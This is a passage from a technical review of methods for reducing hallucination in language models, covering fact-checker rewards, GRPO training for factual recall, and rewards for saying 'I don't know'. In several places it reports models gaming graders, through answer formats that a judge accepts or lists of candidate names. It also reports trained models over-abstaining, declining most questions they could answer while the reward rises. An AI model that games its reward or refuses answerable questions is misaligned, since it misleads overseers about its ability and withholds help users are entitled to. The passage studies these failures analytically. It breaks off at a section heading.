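At a task score of 0.75, g is below 0.01, so false claims barely reduce the total. At 0.85 it is 0.5, and at 0.95 it is 0.99. A model therefore gains little by omitting so much that its task score falls. Oddly, though, a very inaccurate answer can get a higher total by having a lower task score. If 30% of the weighted claims are false, an answer with a task score of 0.95 gets a total of 0.65, while one with a task score of 0.75 gets 0.75. Baichuan's error rates were low enough that this probably mattered little.

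With this reward, the share of claims that the evidence contradicted fell from 4.7% to 2.5%, and the share that the checker could not settle fell from 3.6% to 2.1%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, the simple penalty reduced false claims about as much but lowered the medical score sharply.

Baichuan also tested whether the model's claims agreed with its internal knowledge. After training, 44.9% of the remaining false claims agreed with it, a higher share than before. *Baichuan-M3* concludes that the training keeps the model within what it knows instead of adding knowledge, and that most of the remaining errors are honest mistakes. The increase supports the first conclusion, but the second is too strong because more than half of the remaining false claims did not fully match what the model seemed to know.

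### The fact-checker as teacher and judge

Automatic checkers are noisy. Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors their checker found and compared this ranking with one based on human annotations. The rank correlation was 0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, the checker and the annotators ordered about two out of three pairs of answers the same way. The checker was still accurate enough for useful training, perhaps because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs.

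Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because training moves the model towards whatever the checker wrongly accepts. For example, Baichuan saves on web searches by reusing earlier verdicts for similarly worded claims, and its researchers acknowledge that this can treat two different doses of a drug as the same claim. A wrong dose could then repeatedly go unpenalized. The small model that extracts claims during training also misses 27% of those that GPT-5 finds.

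If the same checker supplies the training signal and the final score, such mistakes inflate the result. The large gap between the ANAH-v2 and FActScore results in the Mask-DPO experiment suggests that this effect could be large, although the two checkers also count different things. F-DPO's main results have the same weakness because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and judged the trained models, though its ratings correlated well with human ones on a sample (r = 0.8). Chen and colleagues used different models to check claims in training and in the final test, but both checks followed the VeriScore method. They did no human check because of the cost, which they put at $4 per answer. Checking 200 answers would cost $800, which is little compared with the cost of training on dozens of high-end processors.

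The best evidence that the gains are real comes from an early version of the Llama experiments, reported in the preprint of *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). Paid annotators counted the errors in answers from Llama 1 7B before and after DPO.

| Answers | Judge | Instruction tuning only | After DPO ranked by FActScore | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
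| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
| Medical | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
| Medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

Human raters confirmed the full gain on biographies but only about two-thirds of it on medical questions. They checked claims against the relevant Wikipedia article, as FActScore does, so this test could not show whether the training had also made the model less likely to state true facts that Wikipedia omits.

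## Rewarding correct short answers with reinforcement learning

A short factual answer is far easier to check than a biography, because a program only has to compare it with a reference answer. Developers first used correctness rewards mainly for mathematics and code. Since 2025, researchers have also applied them to factual questions, and the trained models became better at recalling facts that the training questions did not cover, though the reason is less clear.

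### How GRPO works

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, r.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage: A = (r − the group's mean reward) ÷ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).
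4. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

Developers usually also limit how far one step can move the probabilities, and add a KL penalty like the one in RLHF.

If a model is asked eight times who edited *Oppenheimer* and names Jennifer Lame once, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer has an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.33, or +2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. The table shows how these advantages change with the number of right answers.

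| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO strongly reinforces a correct answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. But if all eight answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so GRPO can only reinforce a fact that the model states at least occasionally. A lucky guess earns the same reward as real recall, which discourages abstention.

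### Four methods from the same starting models

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, give the most direct comparison of tuning methods for factual recall. They used versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and told them to answer with a single name or phrase and no written reasoning. The paper's tables label the starting models "Base", but all three had already been instruction-tuned, so some of the improvement could be the recovery of recall that the earlier tuning had suppressed. They did not test the untuned models, so how much is unknown.

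They trained each model in four ways:

- **Instruction tuning (SFT):** The model imitates the reference answers.
- **DPO:** The reference answer is the preferred one, and the rejected one is the wrong answer that the model gave most often in 16 attempts.
- **Rejection fine-tuning:** The model answers each question five times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains to imitate one of the right ones. The updated model then repeats the process, for up to 15 rounds.
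- **Reinforcement learning:** GRPO with groups of five answers and a reward of 1 or 0.

The training sets had 10,000 questions each for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 5,000 for PopQA and 2,000 for SimpleQA. To make sure the training and test sets shared no facts, the researchers searched for similar questions and had a language model decide whether two questions asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 Natural Questions test questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether answers were right, both for the reward and in the final test.

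The table shows the percentage of right answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (already instruction-tuned) | 30.15 | 63.54 | 23.52 | 5.43 |
| SFT | 29.45 | 62.35 | 29.52 | 5.43 |
| DPO | 30.48 | 64.40 | 24.49 | 5.11 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.70 | 65.21 | 27.75 | 5.52 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.39 | 69.89 | 31.44 | 4.74 |

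Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 16 points in Llama, 14 in OLMo and 13 in Qwen. Excluding SimpleQA, the average gain across models and datasets was about 10 points. Larger models also benefited, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, worked about as well as GRPO. Extra computation when answering helped the original model less than training did. Asking it to reason step by step gave some improvement, but taking the most common of 32 answers hardly helped.

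Reinforcement learning had a much smaller advantage over SFT on PopQA, at 1.9 points in Llama, 1.7 in OLMo and 0.2 in Qwen. PopQA's questions follow a few fixed templates, so SFT on reference answers may teach a model what kind of answer each template calls for.

### Fresh answers or negative feedback

Yang and colleagues attribute the success of reinforcement learning to the combination of training on the model's own current answers and making the wrong ones less likely. Rejection fine-tuning does only the first. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested the two features separately in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* and found that training on current answers accounted for most of the gain.

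They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 PopQA questions that it had failed to answer correctly in three attempts. Each question's subject and answer never appeared near each other in a large public pretraining corpus, which suggests that the model had not seen the fact. They tested it on 208 other questions that it had also failed three times, but whose facts were common in the corpus. The two sets had no kinds of fact in common. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, and the test questions asked about composers, parents, capitals and so on.

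| Training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | 2 (1.0%) |
| Imitating its own right answers, collected once | 5 (2.4%) |
| GRPO on answers collected once | 7 (3.4%) |
| GRPO, new answers every epoch | 16 (7.7%) |
| Imitating its own right answers, new ones for every batch | 20 (9.6%) |
| GRPO, new answers before every update | 21 (10.1%) |

When both methods used fresh answers, GRPO, which adds negative feedback, got only one more question right than rejection fine-tuning, a difference well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues collected new answers for rejection fine-tuning only once per round, which may partly explain why it fell so far behind. With Llama, its accuracy also collapsed after an early peak. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO outperformed rejection fine-tuning with fresh answers in mathematics, so negative feedback may matter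 more for some tasks than others.

One weakness of Zhang and colleagues' experiment is that the reward accepted any response containing a correct name, so a model could increase its reward by listing several candidates. The small absolute numbers are less of a problem, because the researchers chose test questions that the model had failed repeatedly.

### Reaching stored facts or learning new ones

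Since the test questions covered different facts from the training questions, the models cannot simply have memorised the answers during training. Yang and colleagues argue that training made facts already in the weights easier to reach. Their first piece of evidence is that training mostly corrected answers to questions the original model already got right some of the time. They took Natural Questions test items that the original model got wrong with greedy decoding, then sampled 128 more answers to each from that model. The trained model got 6–13% of the questions right when the correct answer never appeared in those samples, about 52% when it appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it appeared at least 65 times.

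They also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. On Natural Questions, the trained models did about as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap between them narrowed substantially by 256 attempts. One would expect this if training takes right answers that the original model rarely gave and makes them the most likely ones.

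However, a model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. A model that picks at random among 100 plausible names has a 92% chance of picking the right one at least once in 256 tries. The original models' high scores at 256 attempts therefore overstate how many facts they had stored. The improvement on the first attempt is harder to explain by luck.

Research on mathematics and science has found a similar pattern. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning made the majority answer right more often without improving pass@k. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they were trained from. The released models improved mainly by finishing within the token limit and by being right more reliably. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets,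 after subtracting the reverse cases.

### The value of questions the model almost never answers

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model learns most from questions that it gets right about half the time, as one might expect. They sorted the training questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA by how many of the original model's 128 answers to each question were correct. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group and measured how much of the full improvement each group produced.

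| Right answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The questions with no right answer made up only about 18% of the full training data. Training on a mixture of these questions and the middle group produced the whole gain.

If a model gives the right answer once in 200 attempts, 128 samples have a 53% chance of missing it. Yang and colleagues' training runs collected five answers per question in each of eight epochs, which gives an 18% chance of at least one success even if the model doesn't improve along the way. When a success occurs, GRPO strongly reinforces it. The average reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily during training. Easy questions, by contrast, often produce groups in which every answer is right, so the model learns nothing from them.

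This is almost the opposite of instruction tuning, where training on unfamiliar facts does the most harm. The difference is probably that GRPO raises the probability only of answers the model has produced itself. When the model gets a question wrong every time, training does not change its answers to that question or teach it to state something it cannot recall.

The result also shows that the models learned something general, because practice on one set of very hard questions improved answers to others. It doesn't show whether training improved recall or taught the models to phrase their answers in a way the judge accepts.

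### Answer style as an alternative explanation

Answer format can account for a large share of a reported gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models that were trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then scored higher on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. Asked for a runner's average speed, one model ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before this training. Afterwards, it gave the same answer but put the letter in a box, as it had in its mathematics training. A scoring program that read only boxed answers marked the first answer wrong and the second right. When Lyu used a program that recognised both forms, 82% of the reported gain disappeared across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, but almost none disappeared in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models from another project.

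Yang and colleagues' experiment should be less vulnerable, because their prompt asked for a single short answer from the start and a language model judged the replies by meaning. Training on one dataset also improved scores on the others, apart from SimpleQA, so the models did not just learn the habits of one question set. SFT provides another check, because it trains a model on thousands of answers in exactly the dataset's style. It did not improve Llama's score on Natural Questions and added only two to three points for the other models. This check is imperfect, since the unfamiliar facts in the reference answers could have harmed recall and hidden a benefit from learning the style.

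The researchers' human evaluation suggests that style still played a part. People and the Qwen judge each assessed 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, all to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Answers accepted | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the Qwen judge | 45 | 59 | 14 |
| By people | 56 | 64 | 8 |

This check supports Yang and colleagues' claim that the models had not learned to fool the judge, because the judge never accepted an answer that people rejected. But the judge wrongly rejected 11 correct answers before training and only 5 afterwards. About six of the 14 points therefore came from correct answers that had become easier for the judge to recognise. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and even the eight-point gain in people's ratings has a standard error of about seven points. A much larger human check would be needed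 to establish how much of the improvement is better recall.

The rule for separating training and test facts also allows some overlap. It counts "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" and "Which author created the character Hermione Granger?" as different facts, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. Rewarding "J.K. Rowling" for the second question could easily help with the first. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter separation, training and testing on different kinds of fact, and still found an improvement.

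### Exact matching and very hard questions

The checker also has to recognise correct answers during training. When Yang and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with an exact-match reward, most of the improvement on Natural Questions disappeared.

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.15 | 22.79 | 21.42 |
| Exact match | 32.12 | 24.15 | 25.12 |
| Qwen judge | 46.39 | 36.91 | 34.12 |

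They attribute this to the scarcity of rewards. An exact-match reward scores a right answer with extra words the same as a wrong one, so training may even make that answer less likely. The result is also evidence against a purely stylistic explanation, because no reward teaches a dataset's style more directly than exact match, yet training with it added only one to four points.

Even the more lenient reward did not help on SimpleQA. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen and rose by 0.8 for OLMo, changes of at most 17 questions out of 2,192. Yang and colleagues again attribute this to scarce rewards. A model that is right about 4% of the time will get every answer wrong in at least four out of five groups, so it learns nothing from most of the training data.

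That cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on the other three datasets received plenty of rewards and still did not improve much on SimpleQA. It seems more likely that models of this size never stored most of the facts SimpleQA covers. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts tested, so those models fail for a different reason. Nobody has reported the same four-way comparison on such a model.

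### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Yang and colleagues excluded written reasoning so that they could study direct recall. Other researchers have found that reasoning helps models recall facts, even when the question doesn't require any reasoning. Calderon and colleagues report that the strongest models could recall 10–20% of the facts only if they reasoned first.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why. They used models in which reasoning can be switched on or off, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, and sampled 100 answers to each question in both modes. Reasoning raised accuracy on the first attempt, and its advantage over direct answers often grew with more attempts. In some cases it almost doubled the share of questions that a model could answer at all. The gain from reinforcement learning without reasoning instead shrank with more attempts.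 Reasoning therefore seems to help models recall some facts that they rarely or never produce in repeated direct answers.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the text mattered. But very long filler made the results worse, and no amount of filler worked as well as real reasoning.

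The rest comes from recalling related facts. Without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement over repeated attempts and worked much better than filler of the same length.

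False facts recalled during reasoning carry over into the answer. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right in 71.1% of cases when every fact in the reasoning was correct, but in only 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. Comparing reasoning with and without false facts on the same question reduced the gap considerably but did not remove it. If the model could always choose reasoning with only correct facts, its accuracy would rise from 56.9% to 59.8%. The researchers used web search to identify such reasoning, which the model could not do from memory alone, so the higher figure is an estimate of what better training might achieve.

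Zhang and colleagues found that a prompt can provide some of the same benefit. On PopQA, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat the chat model DeepSeek-V3 by 51.3% to 43.0% when both had to answer directly. When prompted to go through related people, places and works first, both scored 56.9%. The chat model had evidently stored facts that it failed to retrieve when answering directly.

### Training models to reason about facts

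Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, combined reasoning with a correctness reward. They found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved recall in reasoning models but mostly did not help with mathematics, which suggested that the models had not learned to reason well about facts. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. An exact match scored 1 point, a longer answer containing the right one scored 0.5, and a reply in the wrong format lost 0.1.

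The first figure in each table cell is exact-match accuracy. The second comes from a looser test, in which another model extracts the main answer from the reply and software checks whether that answer contains the reference answer.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 / 60.1 | 6.0 / 30.7 | 1.8 / 3.5 |
| Imitating its own successful reasoning | 38.8 / 63.8 | 6.1 / 31.5 | 1.9 / 4.0 |
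| Reinforcement learning | 63.6 / 70.0 | 18.2 / 34.9 | 3.3 / 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact-match accuracy rose by 27 points, but the looser measure by only 10. Most of the exact-match gain came from shorter, tidier answers. The four-point gain on Natural Questions is better evidence of improved recall, because the model had not trained on that dataset. On SimpleQA, the looser measure barely changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that Ma and Hewitt did not separate better access to stored facts from exposure to the training data, so overlapping facts may account for part of the TriviaQA gain.

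The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, but not visibly better. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model listed Rabindranath Tagore as a candidate and then answered "Abdul Hamid". After training, it named Rudyard Kipling immediately, without discussing alternatives. In many cases where training corrected the answer, the right one came up earlier. This looks more like the improvement in direct recall that Yang and colleagues observed than like a new ability to search memory step by step.

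### Applying DPO to facts during pretraining

All of these methods depend on the model giving the right answer at least occasionally. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) try to improve recall of facts that the model has a negligible chance of getting right. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, one of their models ranked the right answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about 10⁻³², so no realistic amount of sampling would produce it.

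They trace such errors to the imbalance of pretraining text. If a model sees one answer to a type of question hundreds of times more often than the others, it may learn to give that answer whatever the subject. Their remedy is to push the common falsehood down while teaching the truth. For each type of question, they collect the 20 answers that the model gives most often. They pair the true answer to each question with five wrong ones from this list and train the base model on

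L = L_DPO + λ · L_next-token

The second term is the ordinary pretraining loss on the true statement. Despite its name, the method trains on fixed pairs and does not reward newly generated answers. The table shows accuracy on PopQA.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
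| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

DPO alone made the models worse on PopQA, although it helped on another dataset. Liu and colleagues attribute this to DPO's relative loss, which can fall without the true answer becoming more likely. The next-token loss directly trains the model to make that answer more likely. Llama's drop to 13.4% after ordinary training on the facts is hard to explain and suggests that the training was unstable.

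These gains are larger than those from reinforcement learning. However, Liu and colleagues trained on about 13,000 of PopQA's 14,000 questions, three times each, and the paper's main text describes no separate set of test facts. The scores therefore mostly measure how well the models learned facts supplied in this training, not how well they recalled facts from pretraining.

Liu and colleagues recommend applying the method before instruction tuning because, they argue, new knowledge is harder to add to tuned models. Their results only weakly support this. On PopQA, the tuned version of Qwen3-4B gained 22.5 points and the base version 24.6. The method preserved other abilities much better than SFT on the same kind of data. SFT reduced the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.6% to 0.5%, while training with the combined loss reduced it only to 81.0%. However,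 the combined loss also lowered the score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by almost six points.

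## Teaching a model to say it does not know

A reward based only on whether an answer is correct can improve recall, but it gives no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want a model to abstain can train it on examples of abstention, or use a reward that scores a wrong answer lower than "I don't know". Both approaches sharply reduce false answers, but they can also make a model decline questions it could answer correctly, and in some training runs the model stopped answering altogether.

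### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student sitting an exam. If a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, the student should always guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines score answers this way and give no credit for abstaining.

They also explain why a base model produces false answers in the first place. A model that assigns a probability to every possible reply can be used to sort valid replies from false ones, by accepting those above a cutoff. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

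error rate ≥ 2 · (share of replies sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid replies to a question, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the cutoff. A question about a birthday has 364 false dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. Because one person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's, the model is bad at telling the right date from false ones when a birthday is rarely mentioned. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

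Abstaining more often than the training text does makes δ large, so the bound does not apply to a model that abstains often enough. For this reason, OpenAI's article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), likewise attributes the initial errors to facts without repeated support in the training data, and their persistence to accuracy-based scoring.

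A count of benchmarks can show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects models. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Two models were trained on Natural Questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and both stopped abstaining. The effect on wrong answers depended on how often the model had abstained before. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had declined to answer only 6% of the questions, and better recall cut its wrong answers from 55.3% to 43.7%. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct had declined to answer 32.5%, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0% even though it also got more questions right.

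### The threshold for answering

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model's best guess has a chance q of being right, answering earns an average of

q − c(1 − q)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when

q > c/(1 + c)

The model should answer if its chance of being right is above 50% when c = 1, or above 75% when c = 3.

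| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, c = 1 | Average score for answering, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 |

A developer can also choose a required confidence t and set the penalty to t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues give this formula, but they list a penalty of 2 for a confidence of 75%, where the formula gives 3.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the instructions of established benchmarks state how confident a model should be before it answers and the penalty for a wrong answer. A single model can then adapt to the stated threshold and do well under every penalty, whereas if the threshold is hidden, cautious and bold models will each do better under different penalties. The paper also argues that separate hallucination tests would change little as long as the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing.

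The rule works only if a model can reasonably estimate its chance of being right. Tuning often makes models overconfident, so stating a penalty in the instructions may not be enough, and the model may have to learn when to abstain.

### Relabelling questions the model cannot answer

The supervised method, R-Tuning, changes the target answers in the instruction-tuning data. In the version that Wei and colleagues compared with TruthRL, the target becomes "I don't know" if the original model answers the training question incorrectly in all 256 attempts, and otherwise remains the reference answer.

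This removes the facts the model is least able to recall and gives it an alternative to guessing. But the cutoff is crude. A question the model gets right once in 256 attempts keeps its reference answer, although with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. The labels also reflect the model's recall before training and don't change as that recall changes.

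Despite the lenient cutoff, tuned models often abstain too much. Gao and colleagues found that training Llama with R-Tuning on Natural Questions raised its abstention rate on that dataset from 6.0% to 56.8%. Wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4%, and right answers fell from 38.7% to 24.8%. The model avoided about 2.7 wrong answers for each right one it lost, which is a good trade if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

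The same model did much worse on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions it had not been trained on. The original model got 81.7% of these right. After R-Tuning, it got 10.3% right and declined to answer 87.8%. It lost more than four right answers for every wrong one it avoided. The model had apparently learned to abstain on unfamiliar kinds of question, even when it could answer them.

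Wei and colleagues found the same problem in mathematics. After R-Tuning on factual questions, a model declined 91.3% of the school problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Becker and colleagues' rewritten answers also caused some unwarranted refusals, but far fewer.

### A reward with three outcomes

TruthRL uses the scoring rule with c = 1 as a three-way reward in reinforcement learning, so it trains directly on the truthfulness score. Wei and colleagues compared it with a binary reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. Both versions use GRPO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question.

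The three-way reward encourages abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. If a group contains R right answers and W wrong ones, its total reward is R − W. When this is negative, an abstention's reward of 0 is above the group average, so training makes abstaining more likely. With a general penalty c, abstention gains when R is less than cW, which is the same as

R/(R + W) < c/(1 + c)

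GRPO therefore applies the answering threshold to the model's success rate within the group. The table shows the advantages when c = 1 for three groups of eight responses, where each group includes three abstentions.

| Other five responses | Abstention, right-or-wrong reward | Abstention, three-way reward | Wrong answer, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 5 wrong | 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
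| 2 right, 3 wrong | −0.58 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| 4 right, 1 wrong | −1.00 | −0.54 | −1.98 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, abstaining never has a positive advantage.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. A larger Llama model marked the answers. The prompt told all the models to answer "I don't know" if they were unsure.

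The comparison methods had different training:

- **Prompting** used the original model without further training.
- **SFT** updated all the weights for one epoch to imitate the reference answers, including those to questions the model could not answer.
- **Rejection fine-tuning** used the model's own successful reasoning, or reasoning that ended in "I don't know" if all 256 attempts had failed.
- **RLHF** followed the general method of InstructGPT. The paper does not describe the preference data or the reward model.

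The table gives Llama's average percentages over the four test sets when it was given no retrieved documents. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38% |
| SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 25% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 | 36% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 37% |
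| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 | 26% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60% |

Compared with prompting, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than 32 points and lowered accuracy by only about one point. The right-or-wrong reward gave the highest accuracy, but the extra right answers came with many more wrong ones. It is preferable only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about an eighth (0.13) of the credit for a right one.

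R-Tuning's attempted answers were no more accurate than the original model's, so by this measure it gained little from choosing which questions to answer. It compared better with SFT, giving 5 points fewer right answers but 42 points fewer wrong ones. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from imitating reference answers rather than from learning to abstain.

That imitation may also have taught the models to skip their reasoning. SFT reduced Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 83.0% to 16.3%, which is hard to explain by unfamiliar facts. The fall from 32.1% to 24.8% on factual questions could have the same cause, at least in part, since the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and some questions needed it. The RLHF result is even harder to interpret, and we can conclude little from it about RLHF in general without details of what the reward model preferred.

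With Qwen, R-Tuning hallucinated slightly less than the three-way reward (11.3% against 12.9%), but it answered only 9.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 18.6%. If a correct answer earns one point, R-Tuning scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than 5.5 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than about 85% confident. A model that cautious could suit some medical uses but would make a poor general assistant.

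### Testing the parts of TruthRL

*TruthRL* reports in its abstract that hallucination fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Those figures are for Llama on CRAG with retrieved web pages, so they do not measure parametric knowledge alone. Most of the additional experiments also used retrieval, but they help explain the method.

One experiment compared TruthRL with DPO. In the DPO pairs, "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer for questions the model had failed in every attempt. For other questions, a right answer was preferred to a wrong one. Average hallucination was 51.1% after one round of DPO, compared with 54.1% for prompting. Repeating the process with new answers reduced it to 31.7% by the third additional round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. TruthRL reached 18.8%. As with recall, training on new answers seems to matter, though TruthRL's reward and the DPO pairs also treat abstention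 differently.

Changing the reward for abstaining moved the balance in the expected direction:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best because it gives the highest truthfulness score. That score uses the same values as this neutral reward, so the result partly reflects the choice of measure. If the score used an error penalty of 3, the version given a positive reward for abstaining would score higher.

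Wei and colleagues tried a more elaborate reward that gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed 256 times. Average truthfulness fell from 25.6 to 23.2, perhaps because the model learned to answer some of those questions during training while the labels still marked them as unknown.

Changing how answers were marked had a much larger effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked them with fixed matching rules, hallucination fell to 3.6%, but truthfulness was −3.6, so accuracy must have been about zero and the model had declined almost every question. The rules probably marked many correct answers as wrong because of how they were worded, so training favored declining over answering.

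### How abstention takes over

Gao and colleagues saw the same collapse even with a language model as the judge. When they trained Llama on Natural Questions with TruthRL's reward, accuracy dropped early in training while abstention rose. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question. Larger batches made the drop in accuracy less severe.

They traced it to the mix of responses at the start of training. Among the groups that affect abstention, the most common were those containing only wrong answers and abstentions. Training on these groups always favours abstaining, so the model becomes less willing to answer before it has had much chance to improve its recall. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", the group gives GRPO no training signal.

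Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain why the KL penalty does not pull the model back. In their simplified model, the probability of answering is p = σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts. For a question with success chance q, the push on v is

p(1 − p) · [(1 + c)q − c − β(v − v₀)]

The first two terms in the square brackets give the average score for answering. The last is the KL penalty, which pushes the model back towards the starting value, v₀. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. When the model rarely answers, both the reward and the KL penalty have little effect.

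If each question had its own v, this would do little harm, because training would raise v for the questions the model can answer. But a language model uses the same weights for all questions. Suppose a training set has 30 questions that the model gets right 90% of the time and 70 that it gets right 20% of the time. With c = 1, answering all of them scores 41 − 59 = −18 points on average, while answering only the first 30 would score 27 − 3 = +24. If training instead reduces the willingness to answer on every question until the model answers none, the score still rises from −18 to 0. A developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement while the model stops answering questions it knows.

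### Withheld facts in a collapsed model

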